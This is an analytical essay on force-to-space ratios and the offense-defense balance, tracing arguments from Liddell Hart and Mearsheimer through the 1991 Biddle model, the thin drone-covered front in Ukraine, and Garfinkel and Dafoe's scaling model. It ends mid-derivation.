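# Force-to-space ratios and how the offense-defense balance changes with investment

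## Why troop density was thought to decide whether a front breaks

The force-to-space ratio, or force density, is the amount of defending force per unit length of front. Military writers have used it for more than a century to explain why some fronts hold against heavy odds while others collapse under attack by an army no larger than the defender's. It also suggests that invasion becomes harder when two neighboring countries both double their armies, even though their relative strength stays the same. The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart and, two decades later, the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that more troops on the same length of border leave an attacker fewer weak places to strike. In 2019 the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe turned the idea into a formal measure and extended it beyond land war.

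The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Most political scientists who studied it looked for its causes in geography and weapons. In the literature that Biddle (1989) surveyed in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, mobility is usually the key, so tanks and open plains count as favoring attackers, and machine guns, barbed wire and forests as favoring defenders. Critics such as Jonathan Shimshoni answered that weapons and terrain can't be sorted this way, because a defending army also attacks, locally and in counterattack. The argument from density avoids this dispute because it is about how many troops stand on a given amount of ground.

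The force-to-force ratio is the size of the attacking force divided by the size of the defending force, and it depends on where one counts. Two armies may be equal across the whole theater of war while one outnumbers the other several times over on the short stretch where it chooses to attack. The carrying capacity of the ground limits this massing. It is the largest force that can usefully fight side by side on a given stretch, and it depends on roads, rivers, woods and towns. Soldiers have long relied on the 3:1 rule, a rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack to achieve a breakthrough, meaning passage through the defended line into the area behind it.

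The idea of a necessary density is older than Liddell Hart. Biddle, Gray and colleagues (1991), in *Defense at Low Force Levels*, traced it to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held in the 1830s that an army of a given size can occupy only so much ground but did not put a number on it. The French officer Jean Colin and the German officer Wilhelm Balck did so in the years before 1914. They studied the wars in South Africa and Manchuria and concluded that frontal assaults on a modern defense almost always failed if the defender had enough men per meter. Colin added that the line must have no gaps, since each gap gives the attacker two more flanks to strike. Two of his cases, both from the Russo-Japanese War, suggest that density alone did not decide whether a front broke. The Russians held both the Sha-ho and the Mukden fronts with about four men per meter. At the Sha-ho they bunched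 in separate strongpoints, and the Japanese pierced the front. At Mukden they spread out evenly along an unbroken trench, and the Japanese had to go around the end of it to win.

### Liddell Hart and the network of fire

Liddell Hart took up the question in the late 1930s and gave his full account in 1960, in an article called "The Ratio of Troops to Space" and a chapter of his book *Deterrent or Defense*. He began with battles in which the larger force should have won quickly but did not. In 1915 the Germans held the Western Front with about 6,000 men per mile against local odds of roughly five to one. In the autumn of 1918 the Allies outnumbered the Germans three to one overall and up to sixteen to one at chosen points, but by his reckoning they still failed to break through the network of German lines. Late in the Second World War, German defenders held out for long periods against odds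 of five or even seven to one.

Liddell Hart's explanation was that troops who stand close enough together can cover their whole front with a "closely interwoven network of fire". An attacker then has to advance straight into that fire, and even one with a large superiority makes only slow progress and takes heavy losses. If the defenders are too few to cover the front, gaps open, and an attacker with no great advantage in numbers can slip through and strike them from the side and rear. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that Liddell Hart counted a defense as successful if it held for a long time, and that the Germans lost most of the battles he cited. His cases still support the narrower claim that a dense front gives way slowly.

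He also thought the necessary density had fallen as weapons gained range and power, and as radio, aircraft and motor transport let commanders find an attack and move troops to meet it. The figures below are his. To make the wars comparable, the last column converts divisions into men at 18,000 per division, the size his First World War figure implies.

| War or battle | Liddell Hart's figure | Men per mile |
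|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 20,000 men per mile | 20,000 |
| American Civil War, early | 12,000 men per mile | 12,000 |
| American Civil War, late | 5,000 men per mile | 5,000 |
| Boer War | 600–800 men per mile | 600–800 |
| Russo-Japanese War | 8,000 men per mile | 8,000 |
| First World War, active sectors | 1 division per 3 miles | 6,000 |
| France, 1940 | 1 division per 3.5 miles | about 5,100 |
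| El Alamein, 1942 | 1 division per 8 miles | about 2,300 |
| Normandy, 1944 | 1 division per 10 miles | 1,800 |
| Eastern Front, Second World War | 1 division per 20 miles | 900 |

Liddell Hart counted troops inconsistently. As Biddle and colleagues noted, his figures for the Russo-Japanese War, France and El Alamein are averages over a whole theater. His figure of 6,000 men per mile for the First World War includes reserves, while a second figure for the same war, 3,000 to 4,500, excludes them. The decline in troop density from Napoleon to the Eastern Front is too large for these inconsistencies to explain, but the figures can't establish a precise minimum, because excluding reserves can by itself halve the First World War figure. Liddell Hart was still confident that the 1960 planning guidelines set troop requirements too high. He reasoned that if the Boers could hold a line at 800 men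 per mile with rifles and horses, a modern army should manage with fewer.

Liddell Hart used the term "tactical minimum" for the density a defender needs where the fighting happens. He distinguished it from the "strategic minimum", the smallest force that can defend the whole length of a theater. The strategic minimum can be far lower per mile, since a defender rarely has to guard every sector at once. Napoleon held the frontier of France with about 180 men per mile, and the Confederacy held its own frontier with about 250. In the First World War, the armies abandoned this distinction and manned the entire front at close to battle density.

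How thin the whole line can safely be depends on whether reserves can reach a threatened sector before the attacker has done irreparable damage. That depends on how fast each side moves and how well it anticipates the other's movements. In the spring of 1918, the Germans broke into the Allied positions, but they advanced slowly and Allied reserves closed the holes. The tactical minimum therefore varies. It is the lowest density at which the troops on the spot can hold on until help arrives, so faster reserves lower it and faster attackers raise it.

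France in 1940 is a hard case for this theory because Liddell Hart had published his predictions beforehand. In *The Defence of Britain* (1939), he judged that the Polish border was too thinly held to resist Germany and that the French frontier was held densely enough to be safe. In a February 1940 newspaper article, he wrote that an attacker would need a three-to-one advantage across the whole theater, which is stricter than the usual 3:1 rule, since that applies only at the point of attack. Three months later, a German army without that advantage broke through the French front, and France surrendered within weeks.

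Liddell Hart's later explanation still treated density as the cause, but he measured it in a different place. The Allies had considered the Ardennes forest impassable and left it "perilously weak", and their central reserve was small and immobile. The Germans therefore broke through a thin line before reserves could arrive. This account of the campaign is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with his own figures. At one division per 3.5 miles, France was more than twice as densely defended as El Alamein, where he credited the Germans with holding off attackers who outnumbered them by three to one or more. As in Colin's two Russian battles, the theater average was misleading in 1940. Predicting the outcome correctly required knowing the density in the sector the Germans would choose and how quickly the French could move reserves there.

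There is some reason to distrust the explanation because it came from Liddell Hart. Mearsheimer, who revived his theory, also wrote *Liddell Hart and the Weight of History* (1988), which accuses him of reshaping the record after the war to rescue his reputation. *Liddell Hart and the Mearsheimer Critique* (Luvaas, 1990) defends him in part. Luvaas, a historian who had lived in Liddell Hart's house while doing research there, agreed that Liddell Hart had put words in the mouths of captured German generals. But he also pointed to Liddell Hart's prewar caveat that an offensive could still succeed against a defender who lacked the weapons to stop tanks and aircraft. The caveat shows some foresight but doesn't support his density theory, since a shortage of antitank guns is a different weakness from a shortage of men per mile.

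### Mearsheimer's arithmetic

Mearsheimer revived the argument in a 1982 article, "Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe", developed it in his book *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), and presented it most fully in "Numbers, Strategy, and the European Balance" (1988). The front ran between the two German states, where NATO faced the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Western planners feared a blitzkrieg, a fast armored thrust that breaks through at one point and drives deep into the rear before the defender can recover.

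He reasons that defenders have an advantage because they fight from protected positions, on ground they know, behind minefields and ditches. Attackers can offset this by massing about three times the defender's strength at one point. But roads and terrain limit how many brigades (formations of a few thousand troops) can attack side by side. Any others have to wait behind and cannot add to the attacker's strength in the first clash. The defender gets stronger on the same stretch with every brigade added to the front. At some density, the attacker can no longer reach three-to-one odds, so the blitzkrieg cannot get started.

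Mearsheimer put numbers on this. He took one brigade per 7 km as the most that an attacker could concentrate, and one brigade per 15 km as a sound minimum for the defender. The local force-to-force ratio follows by division:

local ratio = (km of front per defending brigade) ÷ (km of front per attacking brigade)

If the defender has one brigade per 15 km, the attacker's ratio is 15 ÷ 7, or about 2.1 to 1, which is less than the required three to one. At one brigade per 30 km, the ratio rises to 30 ÷ 7, or about 4.3 to 1, which is more than enough. The attacker gets exactly three to one when the defender has one brigade per 21 km.

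Suppose two neighboring countries share a 300 km border and have ten brigades each. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its brigades evenly, one per 30 km. The attacker fills a 21 km stretch with three brigades. The defender has an average of 0.7 brigades there, so the attacker outnumbers it by 4.3 to 1. If both countries double their armies, the attacker can still fit only three brigades into the stretch, but the defender now has 1.4 there, and the ratio falls to 2.1 to 1. Invasion has become harder even though the two armies are still equal in size. This result depends on the attacker having had enough brigades to fill the stretch before the armies doubled.

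Mearsheimer thought a defender needed replacements as well as density, because casualties thin the line and an attacker with brigades waiting behind the front can replace its losses. To keep the attacker's numerical advantage from growing, the defender has to add troops at a matching rate, either from reserves or by pulling units out of quiet sectors. He also thought a defender could survive some breakthroughs, since mobile reserves may seal the gap and a deep country can absorb the advance. But West Germany was shallow and NATO intended to defend it near the border, so he thought almost any breakthrough there could be disastrous.

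The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that an attacker needs three-to-one odds to break through, which is a rule of thumb. The widest front that each brigade can hold is 7 km multiplied by the odds the attacker needs. If two to one were enough, the limit would be 14 km per brigade, and a defense at Mearsheimer's recommended 15 km would be too thin. If it took five to one, as in one estimate from Normandy, the limit would be 35 km, and a defense of one brigade per 30 km would hold. A denser defense lowers the attacker's odds whatever the threshold, but the maximum spacing, which a government would use to size its army, is directly proportional to the threshold it assumes.

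Joshua Epstein, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, criticized the 3:1 rule and proposed a different model of combat. As Biddle described it, the attacker chooses how hard to press and the defender chooses how readily to give ground, and together these choices determine the movement of the front and the casualties. A defender who withdraws in time loses fewer troops, and an attacker who wants to keep inflicting the same losses has to press harder and accept more losses of its own. If battles work this way, the odds at the point of attack can't determine the outcome alone, because two defenders facing the same odds may fare quite differently. The debate ran in the journal *International Security* in 1988 and 1989, and the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) identifies "Combat Data and the 3:1 Rule", by the military analyst Trevor Dupuy, as its final article.

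Mearsheimer replied in 1989 with "Assessing the Conventional Balance", which based the three-to-one rule on the defender's standing advantages of cover, better firing positions, familiar ground and obstacles. These are good reasons to believe that an attacker needs some superiority, but they do not establish three to one as the threshold. In March 1940, six weeks before the German attack in the west, a correspondent in The Spectator (1940) had already complained of writers who set a numerical factor for success "as if an operation of war were a laboratory experiment". The correspondent accepted only that attacking an entrenched enemy takes some superiority, counting morale and skill, and that surprise changes how much. Epstein has the stronger argument on this point. Biddle and colleagues, who tested their own theory in 1991, also found no minimum density that holds regardless of the attacker's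 size and of both sides' weapons and doctrine.

Another objection is that, even if Mearsheimer's numbers were right, the brigades might not have been in position, and a brigade in its barracks adds nothing to the density of the front. Kenton White, in *Mearsheimer's folly* (2017), argued that Mearsheimer had not allowed for opportunistic Soviet "grabs" that NATO was poorly prepared to repel. The British defense secretary, Francis Pym, had warned the prime minister in 1980 that attacking at short notice, with the prospect of a short war, was much the more attractive option for the Soviet Union. In the version published by Military Strategy Magazine, White also argued more broadly that most studies of NATO's credibility had neglected its actual plans, doctrine and force structures.

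Mearsheimer counted the rate of reinforcement among the four things that decide whether a blitzkrieg succeeds, along with relative strength, terrain and density. But he was referring to the race to the breakthrough sector once fighting has begun, while Pym was worried about the days before. Mobilization mattered just as much to those who thought the two alliances evenly matched. Posen (1988), in *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?*, estimated that NATO's ground forces roughly equaled the Warsaw Pact's, after crediting NATO's greater effort in command and logistics and making "reasonable mobilization assumptions".

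White also held that a long war of attrition would have favored the Warsaw Pact, and he accused Mearsheimer of ignoring this possibility. This objection weakens Mearsheimer's argument less, because the 1982 article claimed that the Soviets could not win quickly. A front dense enough to stop a blitzkrieg may still lose a long war, as the German fronts in Liddell Hart's examples did.

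## Is there a minimum density? The 1991 test and the war in Ukraine

By the late 1980s, the idea of a minimum density had moved from journals into policy. NATO and the Warsaw Pact were negotiating the cuts later set out in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). Most estimates of the smallest force that could hold a front were about one division per 25 to 30 km, and NATO was already close to that. Biddle and colleagues recounted that NATO came to treat this figure as the minimum it had to keep when reducing its forces. Analysts generally assumed that the minimum stayed the same however small the attacking army was. If they were right, equal cuts on both sides could leave NATO unable to defend its border.

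The RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the Pentagon, tried to estimate the number. In *Variables Affecting Central-Region Stability*, Davis, Howe and colleagues (1989) called the "operational minimum" a "highly ambiguous concept" and found that the rules of thumb for it contradicted one another. They offered 27 divisions as an illustration, at a time when NATO might have fielded about 40 in the first month of a war. They thought reasonable people could put the figure anywhere from the low 20s to the mid 30s.

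They also said the minimum applied to one strategy, holding the whole border without losing ground even temporarily. In their simulations, a defender with 18 divisions could still succeed against an equal enemy if it gave ground temporarily while gathering troops to counterattack. They worried more about an enemy that mobilized faster. At equal strength, an attacker could achieve a high force ratio in one or two corps sectors. With a 1.5:1 advantage on the first day, it could achieve 3:1 or 4:1 in three or four sectors.

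### Defense as a race

Biddle and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, another research center serving the Pentagon, replaced the single number with a model of the whole campaign. In it, the attacker masses at a point the defender cannot predict, so the defender spreads part of its army along the front and keeps the rest back as mobile reserves. Troops already facing the enemy cannot easily leave, so only the reserves can move to the threatened point. They set off about four hours after the attack begins, because the commander needs an hour to decide and the orders take three more. The attacker tries to get through the defended zone before enough reserves arrive.

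Density sets the starting positions in this race, by the same logic as Mearsheimer's brigade arithmetic: if both sides halve their forces, an equally large first wave hits a line half as strong, and the attacker gets a head start. Biddle and colleagues also calculated how far the attack would get. It runs out of strength when

h × (defenders on the last line) = attackers still available

where h is the number of attackers lost for each defender lost in the fight for that line. The left side grows as reserves arrive. The right side shrinks through casualties, and because the attacker has to leave troops behind to guard the flanks of its corridor. If the attacker passes the end of the prepared defenses before the two sides balance, it has broken through, and Biddle and colleagues counted the defense as a complete failure.

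Suppose that 3,000 attacking vehicles lose 60 an hour, that the last line starts with 500 vehicles and gains 20 an hour, and that h is 2. The two sides balance after 20 hours, when 1,800 attackers face 900 defenders. At 1.5 km an hour, the attacker will have advanced 30 km by then. A defense 40 km deep would lose that ground but hold, while one 20 km deep would already have collapsed. If the reserves had started ten hours earlier, the last line would have begun with 700 vehicles, and the attack would have stopped after 16 hours and 24 km.

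Both sides can also change how they fight. The defender decides how deep to make its positions, how much to hold in reserve, how much of the reserve to use for counterattack and when to pull back. The attacker decides how fast to advance, and a faster advance means more casualties. A computer program searched for good choices for each side at every force level. At high density, the defender did best with most of its troops forward, and the attacker did best with a slow, methodical advance. As density fell, the defender did better with deep positions, large reserves and strong counterattacks, and the attacker did better by advancing quickly.

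### What the JANUS experiments tested

To test the model, Biddle and colleagues used JANUS, a combat simulation from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that tracked individual weapons across digitized maps of Central Europe. JANUS could simulate a brigade but not a theater with 40 divisions, so they tested only the relationship between the speed of an assault and the attacker's casualties, which they thought the rest of the model depended on. They ran 277 engagements in 55 scenarios, with different odds, weapons and speeds, and specified which results would count against the theory.

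None of those results appeared. Faster assaults produced more casualties, and casualties also rose roughly in proportion to the defender's relative strength. The fitted equation accounted for about 73 percent of the variation in casualties, but the estimated effect of the defender's artillery was too uncertain to support strong conclusions. In a smaller set of runs, attackers' losses were about 9 percent higher for each kilometer of defended ground they had crossed before the assault.

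These experiments compared a model with a more detailed model. They did not test the movement of reserves, the counterattack or the result of a whole campaign. Biddle and colleagues also used the same engagements to set the constants in their equations, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of new battles would be. They had considered using records of past battles, but found that the data were uneven and lacked variables they needed. Their equations do not account for morale, training or infiltration by small groups.

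### A smooth curve, if the defender adapts

Biddle and colleagues applied the model to an 850 km front and measured armies in armored-vehicle equivalents, counting a tank as one and an armored carrier with its infantry as one. When the armies are equal and the defender adapts, the attacker's gain rises gently as both armies shrink. They found no point at which a small further cut turns a sound defense into a hopeless one.

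The result changes if the defender cannot deepen its positions. Biddle and colleagues capped the initial depth at 10 km, the best choice for an army of 45,000 equivalents, and limited how far the defender could fall back. The defense then collapsed once its army dropped below about 40,000. This is very close to the minimum that NATO's planners had in mind. One division per 25 km makes 34 divisions on an 850 km front. Another 17 in reserve brings the total to 51 divisions, or 40,800 vehicles at about 800 per division. In the model, the planners' minimum therefore applies to an army that shrinks without changing how it fights.

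The table gives the predicted gains for particular force levels. The last two rows assume that Eastern Europe stays neutral and the Soviet Union attacks alone.

| Scenario | NATO force (vehicle equivalents) | Attacker-to-defender ratio | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 forces | 43,000 | 1.65:1 | 72 km |
| CFE treaty levels | 37,000 | 1:1 | 31 km |
| Both sides at half of CFE levels | 18,500 | 1:1 | 54 km |
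| Both sides at a quarter of CFE levels | about 9,250 | 1:1 | 52 km |
| Soviet Union alone, both sides at CFE levels | 37,000 | 0.66:1 | 3 km |
| Soviet Union alone, NATO at half of its CFE level | 18,500 | about 1.3:1 | 116 km |

Only the scenarios at 1:1 isolate the effect of density. In these, halving both armies from treaty levels increases the defender's predicted loss by 23 km. The 1988 figure mixes two effects, because the Warsaw Pact then outnumbered NATO by 1.65 to 1. The treaty thinned NATO's line a little but removed that disadvantage, and the predicted loss fell by more than half. The figure of 116 km also mixes the two effects, because NATO loses both density and its numerical advantage if it alone halves its army. That figure should be compared with 3 km, the predicted gain when the Soviet Union attacks alone and NATO has made no further cuts.

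The gain stops growing between half and a quarter of treaty levels because an attacker has to hold ground as well as take it. A small army has too few troops to guard the flanks of its corridor, so the defender's counterattack can break through the flanks just as the attacker broke through the front. When both armies shrink to nothing, the gain is zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe later cited this model in support of their own.

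Warning can almost cancel the effect of density. If the defender learns where the attack will come and starts moving its reserves 36 hours ahead, the predicted gain barely changes between about 5,000 and 35,000 equivalents, because the reserves arrive before the attacker can use its head start. Biddle and colleagues doubted that a defender could count on this much notice, since the attacker could switch to another route in less than 36 hours.

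Their case against a fixed minimum is strong but limited. They conceded that a government could choose the largest loss of territory it would tolerate and read a minimum density off the curve. But that minimum would change with the size of the enemy's army, so it could not serve as a floor for cuts on both sides. Their argument is weaker in assuming that commanders choose well. France in 1940 had a small reserve in the wrong place, and an army that adapts late may suffer the collapse that the ideal defender avoids.

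### Fifteen soldiers per kilometer

Ukraine has held a long front with far fewer soldiers than NATO's planners thought safe. In an April 2026 podcast interview, the military analyst Michael Kofman, who had recently visited the front, estimated that Ukraine had on average about 15 infantrymen per kilometer, or 24 per mile (transcribed in Hvylya's *15 Soldiers per Kilometer*). Trench Art's *Terrified & Alone, Ukraine's Few Infantry Mostly Spot Targets for Drones* (2025) reports that the number had fallen as low as six per kilometer in some sectors, where several hundred would normally stand.

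The front in Ukraine is thinner than its predecessors, but how much thinner depends on which troops are counted. Liddell Hart's figure for the Eastern Front in the Second World War, 900 men per mile, is almost 40 times Kofman's average, but Liddell Hart counted whole divisions, including gunners and drivers, while Kofman counted only infantry on the line. Kofman's interviewer put the total force at a couple of hundred thousand on each side. Over roughly 700 miles, that is a little under 300 per mile, about a third of Liddell Hart's figure.

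Drones do much of what the missing infantry would have done. Kofman thought that Ukraine used 6,000 to 8,000 first-person-view drones a day, an average of five to seven per kilometer of front. A pilot steers each one into its target through an onboard camera. He also warned that videos of single hits mislead, since stopping a tank often takes 30 drones or more. *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), describes a "kill zone" reaching 15 to 25 km from the front, in which drones endanger anyone who moves. Neither army had been able to mass troops or heavy equipment within 30 km of the front for a large breakthrough.

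The density of soldiers and the density of firepower have therefore moved in opposite directions. In 1989, Davis and colleagues had instead expected that a future defense could manage with many fewer tanks and guns but would still need a high density of combat troops. Ukraine's front fits Liddell Hart's idea of a network of fire better than it fits his figures for men per mile, because pilots well behind the line now supply much of the fire.

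In terms of the 1991 model, drones help the defender in two ways. They reduce the force that an attacker can safely concentrate, which has the same effect as a lower carrying capacity, and they provide warning. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the Royal United Services Institute, reports that networks of sensors have made surprise difficult. But drones also hinder the defender's reserves. In 2025 Russian drone units attacked supply roads well behind the front to stop Ukraine from resupplying, rotating and redeploying its troops.

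### Infiltration without breakthrough

Since 2025 Russian infantry have tried to exploit the kind of gaps Liddell Hart feared. Groups of one to three men walk between Ukrainian positions, gather behind them and then attack. Biddle and colleagues had allowed that controlling infiltration might require its own minimum density, so their model neither predicts nor rules out this infiltration.

Ukraine has so far lost ground only slowly through these gaps. Russia took 22 months to capture the city of Pokrovsk. ISW's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025) attributes the final advances to months of attacks on supply routes, which made infiltration possible, rather than to a sudden breakthrough. The city's fall did not open the way to a deeper advance because, according to Kofman, men moving alone or in pairs cannot achieve a breakthrough.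 Many of them also die on the way. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian officer* (2026) put the share at 60 to 70 percent, though this is one side's estimate.

The advance is hard to measure when neither side has a continuous line. For March 2026, one mapping group estimated Russian gains at about 160 square kilometers and another at 25. Using the same method for both periods, ISW found that Russian forces took 2.9 square kilometers a day in the first four months of 2026, down from 9.76 a year earlier. Those figures exclude areas that Russian troops had only infiltrated.

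Writers disagree about whether a thin line is an advantage in itself. Six months into the war, Johnson (2022), in *Ending the Ideology of the Offense, Part II*, argued against Biddle's view that lethal weapons force armies to disperse. He wrote that small units can be overrun and lose their effectiveness after modest casualties. Maurin (2026), in *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine*, describes a fight near Pokrovsk in January 2025 that points the other way. The enemy knew the location of an 80-meter open trench, and the first eight men his unit sent there were out of action within a day. The next four lasted less than ten minutes. A few hundred meters away, six men in two hidden holes held out for ten days. Maurin, who served there as a volunteer, calls this a narrow case, but it suggests that adding soldiers to an exposed position can increase casualties without strengthening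 the defense much.

Analysts also disagree about how far drones can replace soldiers. In February 2026, a commentator in RUSI's *Where do Ukraine and Russia stand on the battlefield* said that manpower was "no longer the critical factor". A day later, RUSI's *The 745 miles at the heart of the war with Russia* included the view that Ukraine had to fix its training and strengthen its front-line units to stop the infiltration. Analysis from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) supports the second view: infiltrators disrupt the drone and mortar teams behind the line, and Ukraine lacks the troops to clear and hold ground after drone strikes. Firepower can replace soldiers only while enough soldiers remain to protect its operators. Trench Art attributed the empty front to a severe shortage of infantry, so its thinness is poor evidence that Ukrainian commanders think a thin line is best.

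An attacker can also penetrate a front that depends on drones by suppressing them locally. Kofman described most of the fighting as a contest between drone units, in which the line shifts once one side drives back the other's crews. In March 2026 Ukrainian armored vehicles got 19 km behind previously observed Russian positions, in an area where Ukraine had prepared its counterattacks carefully. ISW credited Ukraine's gains that spring to better planning, strikes on Russian air defenses and supply routes, and the use of drones to control the air locally for short periods. In late May it judged that neither army could yet turn such attacks into a deep advance.

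## How the balance changes as both armies grow: Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

Political scientists have often described the offense-defense balance as a single number. In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones defined it as the ratio of offensive to defensive investment an attacker needs to win. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that this definition assumes scale is irrelevant. If $3 million is just enough to defeat $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to defeat $2 million. This assumption conflicts with Mearsheimer's arithmetic, in which the attacker's local advantage halves when two equal armies double.

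A later definition, from Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), came closer to allowing for scale. Glaser and Kaufmann were responding to critics who held that the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. They defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory relative to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The balance can therefore differ between a small deployment and a large one, though Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that Glaser and Kaufmann did not draw attention to this. Both definitions treat an attack as either succeeding or failing, with no uncertainty once the investments are known.

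Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrated the effect of scale with a wall. Walling off half the border gains a defender little, because the attacker can go around it, so walling off the whole border gains far more than twice as much. They compared this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border partly because of cost. They thought it plausible that France would have fared better in 1940 if both sides had doubled their resources. But the Allies also believed that the Ardennes forest was impassable, and a larger budget would not have corrected that mistake.

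### Two ways to measure the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe started from a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for each pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is a measure of success, such as the area of land captured. Investment can mean money, military capability or the welfare a country gives up to pay for its forces. The choice matters because doubling a budget may not double military capability. Economists use similar functions to study competition, usually with winning and losing as the only outcomes.

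Two measures of the balance follow from this function. Ratio-for-success fixes a level of success, S*, and compares the defender's investment with the smallest attacking investment that reaches it:

ratio-for-success = D ÷ min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

A higher value means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 balance corresponds to a ratio-for-success of one third, whatever the defender spends.

Success-from-a-ratio instead fixes the ratio of the two investments and gives the success that the attacker can expect. If R* is the defender's investment divided by the attacker's, then

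success-from-a-ratio = F(D/R*, D)

When R* is 1, this is the expected success of an attacker who invests exactly as much as the defender.

Both measures can change as D grows. Growth favors the attacker when a measure rises and the defender when it falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, when a measure rises at sufficiently low levels of investment and falls at sufficiently high ones.

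Garfinkel and Dafoe had a practical reason for studying growth separately from new weapons. Their shorter essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), borrows the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between qualitative and quantitative changes. The arrival of the dreadnought battleship was a qualitative change, and the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was a quantitative one. Armies learn to use a new kind of weapon partly by trial and error, so its effects are hard to foresee. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that the effects of having more of an existing weapon should be easier to predict.

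### The invasion model

The model has three fixed quantities. N is the number of points along the front where the attacker might strike. M, the carrying capacity of the ground, is the largest force either side can usefully concentrate at one point. Beyond that size, troops get in one another's way and make easier targets for artillery. B is the local superiority the attacker needs to break through.

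Garfinkel and Dafoe measured the attacker's success by the size of the force that gets past the defensive line. They assumed the defender keeps its army near the border and cannot tell where the attack will come. All points on the front are alike, and no reinforcements arrive during the battle. To get through at any point, the attacker has to destroy every defender there, losing B troops for each one.

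Under these assumptions, the defender does best to spread its army evenly, with D/N troops at each point. Once a point has M/B defenders, even the largest possible assault fails there, so any more would be wasted. The attacker does best to send the maximum of M troops to as many points as it can. It loses the same number of troops at each point it breaks through, however many it sends, so it gains by attacking fewer points at full strength. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its plan alone.

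The expected size of the breakthrough is the sum, over all points, of the surviving attackers:

E[S] = Σ max{0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N)}

The attacking force at point i, written aᵢ, is M at each point the attacker can fill, the remainder at the next point, and zero elsewhere. The outer "max" means a failed assault counts as zero.

Garfinkel and Dafoe plotted a case with ten points, a concentration limit of one unit and a required superiority of two to one. The table shows this case for two equal armies.

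| Size of each army | Defenders per point | Local force-to-force ratio | Points attacked | Survivors per point | Total breaking through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10:1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5:1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3.3:1 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.5:1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2:1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When each army has one unit, the attacker sends its unit to one point and meets a tenth of the defending army. It loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, the attacker can attack two points, and although it loses more at each, the total that gets through rises to 1.2 units. By four units each, the heavier losses outweigh the gain from attacking more points, and at five, no attackers get through.

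Ratio-for-success follows a similar course. To get one unit through, the attacker needs 1.4 units against a defender of size 1, 1.8 against a defender of size 2 and 5 against a defender of size 4. The ratio of defender to attacker therefore rises from about 0.71 to 1.11, then falls to 0.80. The attacker can succeed with the smaller army only in the second case. Once the defender has more than 4.5 units, no attacker can get a full unit through.

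The curve is less smooth than it looks in the table. With 2.5 units each, the attacker fills two points and has half a unit left over, which is too little to break through at a third point. The total is 1.0, less than with 2 or 3 units each. OD-scaling describes the overall shape of the curve, but small increases in army size can have the opposite effect.

When equal armies of size x exactly fill a whole number of points, the formula reduces to

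E[S] = x × (1 − Bx/NM)

Ignoring the jagged steps, the force that breaks through is largest when x is half of NM/B, or 2.5 in this example. Beyond that point, further growth in both armies reduces it. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not give this simplified formula, but it allows their model to be applied to Mearsheimer's example of two countries with a 300 km border. If a brigade needs at least 7 km of front and the attacker needs three-to-one odds, the turning point is at about seven brigades each, or one per 42 km. Doubling both armies from three brigades to six raises the force that breaks through from about 2.4 brigades to 3.5. Doubling them from ten to twenty reduces it from three brigades to none.

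By this estimate, the Cold War dispute concerned only densities at which growth in both armies helps the defender. Mearsheimer discussed densities between one brigade per 15 km and one per 30 km, all well above one per 42 km.

### Does growth really help the attacker at first?

The first half of the pattern depends heavily on how Garfinkel and Dafoe measured success. In their example, as the armies grow through sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4, the share of the attacking army that gets through falls from 80 percent to 60, 40 and then 20 percent. The local odds also get steadily worse for the attacker. The total force that gets through rises at first only because a smaller share of a larger army can still be a larger force.

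Garfinkel and Dafoe defended their measure as a reasonable proxy for what an attacker can achieve, since a larger force behind the line can take more territory and do more damage to the remaining defenders from the flanks and rear. Their argument is convincing if the attacker's objective stays the same size. Raiding a particular city, for example, may take a certain number of troops, and a very small army won't have enough even if it meets no resistance. The argument is less convincing if the attacker has to defeat the rest of the defending army, because that army has doubled too. In that case, 1.2 units behind a defender of size 2 may be worth less than 0.8 units behind a defender of size 1.

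The second half of the pattern does not have this weakness. At high densities, the size of the breakthrough, the share of the attacking army that survives, and the local odds all fall.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrated their model with the Normandy landings of 1944. Allied deception made the Germans spread their troops over many possible landing sites, while congestion on Sword Beach suggested that the Allies were close to the limit on how many troops they could usefully concentrate. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that if both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have defended every plausible site more easily, and that if both had been much smaller, the Allies might have had too few troops ashore to achieve their objectives.

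### The fixed minimum returns

The model has another consequence, which Garfinkel and Dafoe did not discuss. An assault fails once the defenders at each point number at least M/B. Since the defender spreads its army over N points, no attacker of any size can break through once

D ≥ NM/B

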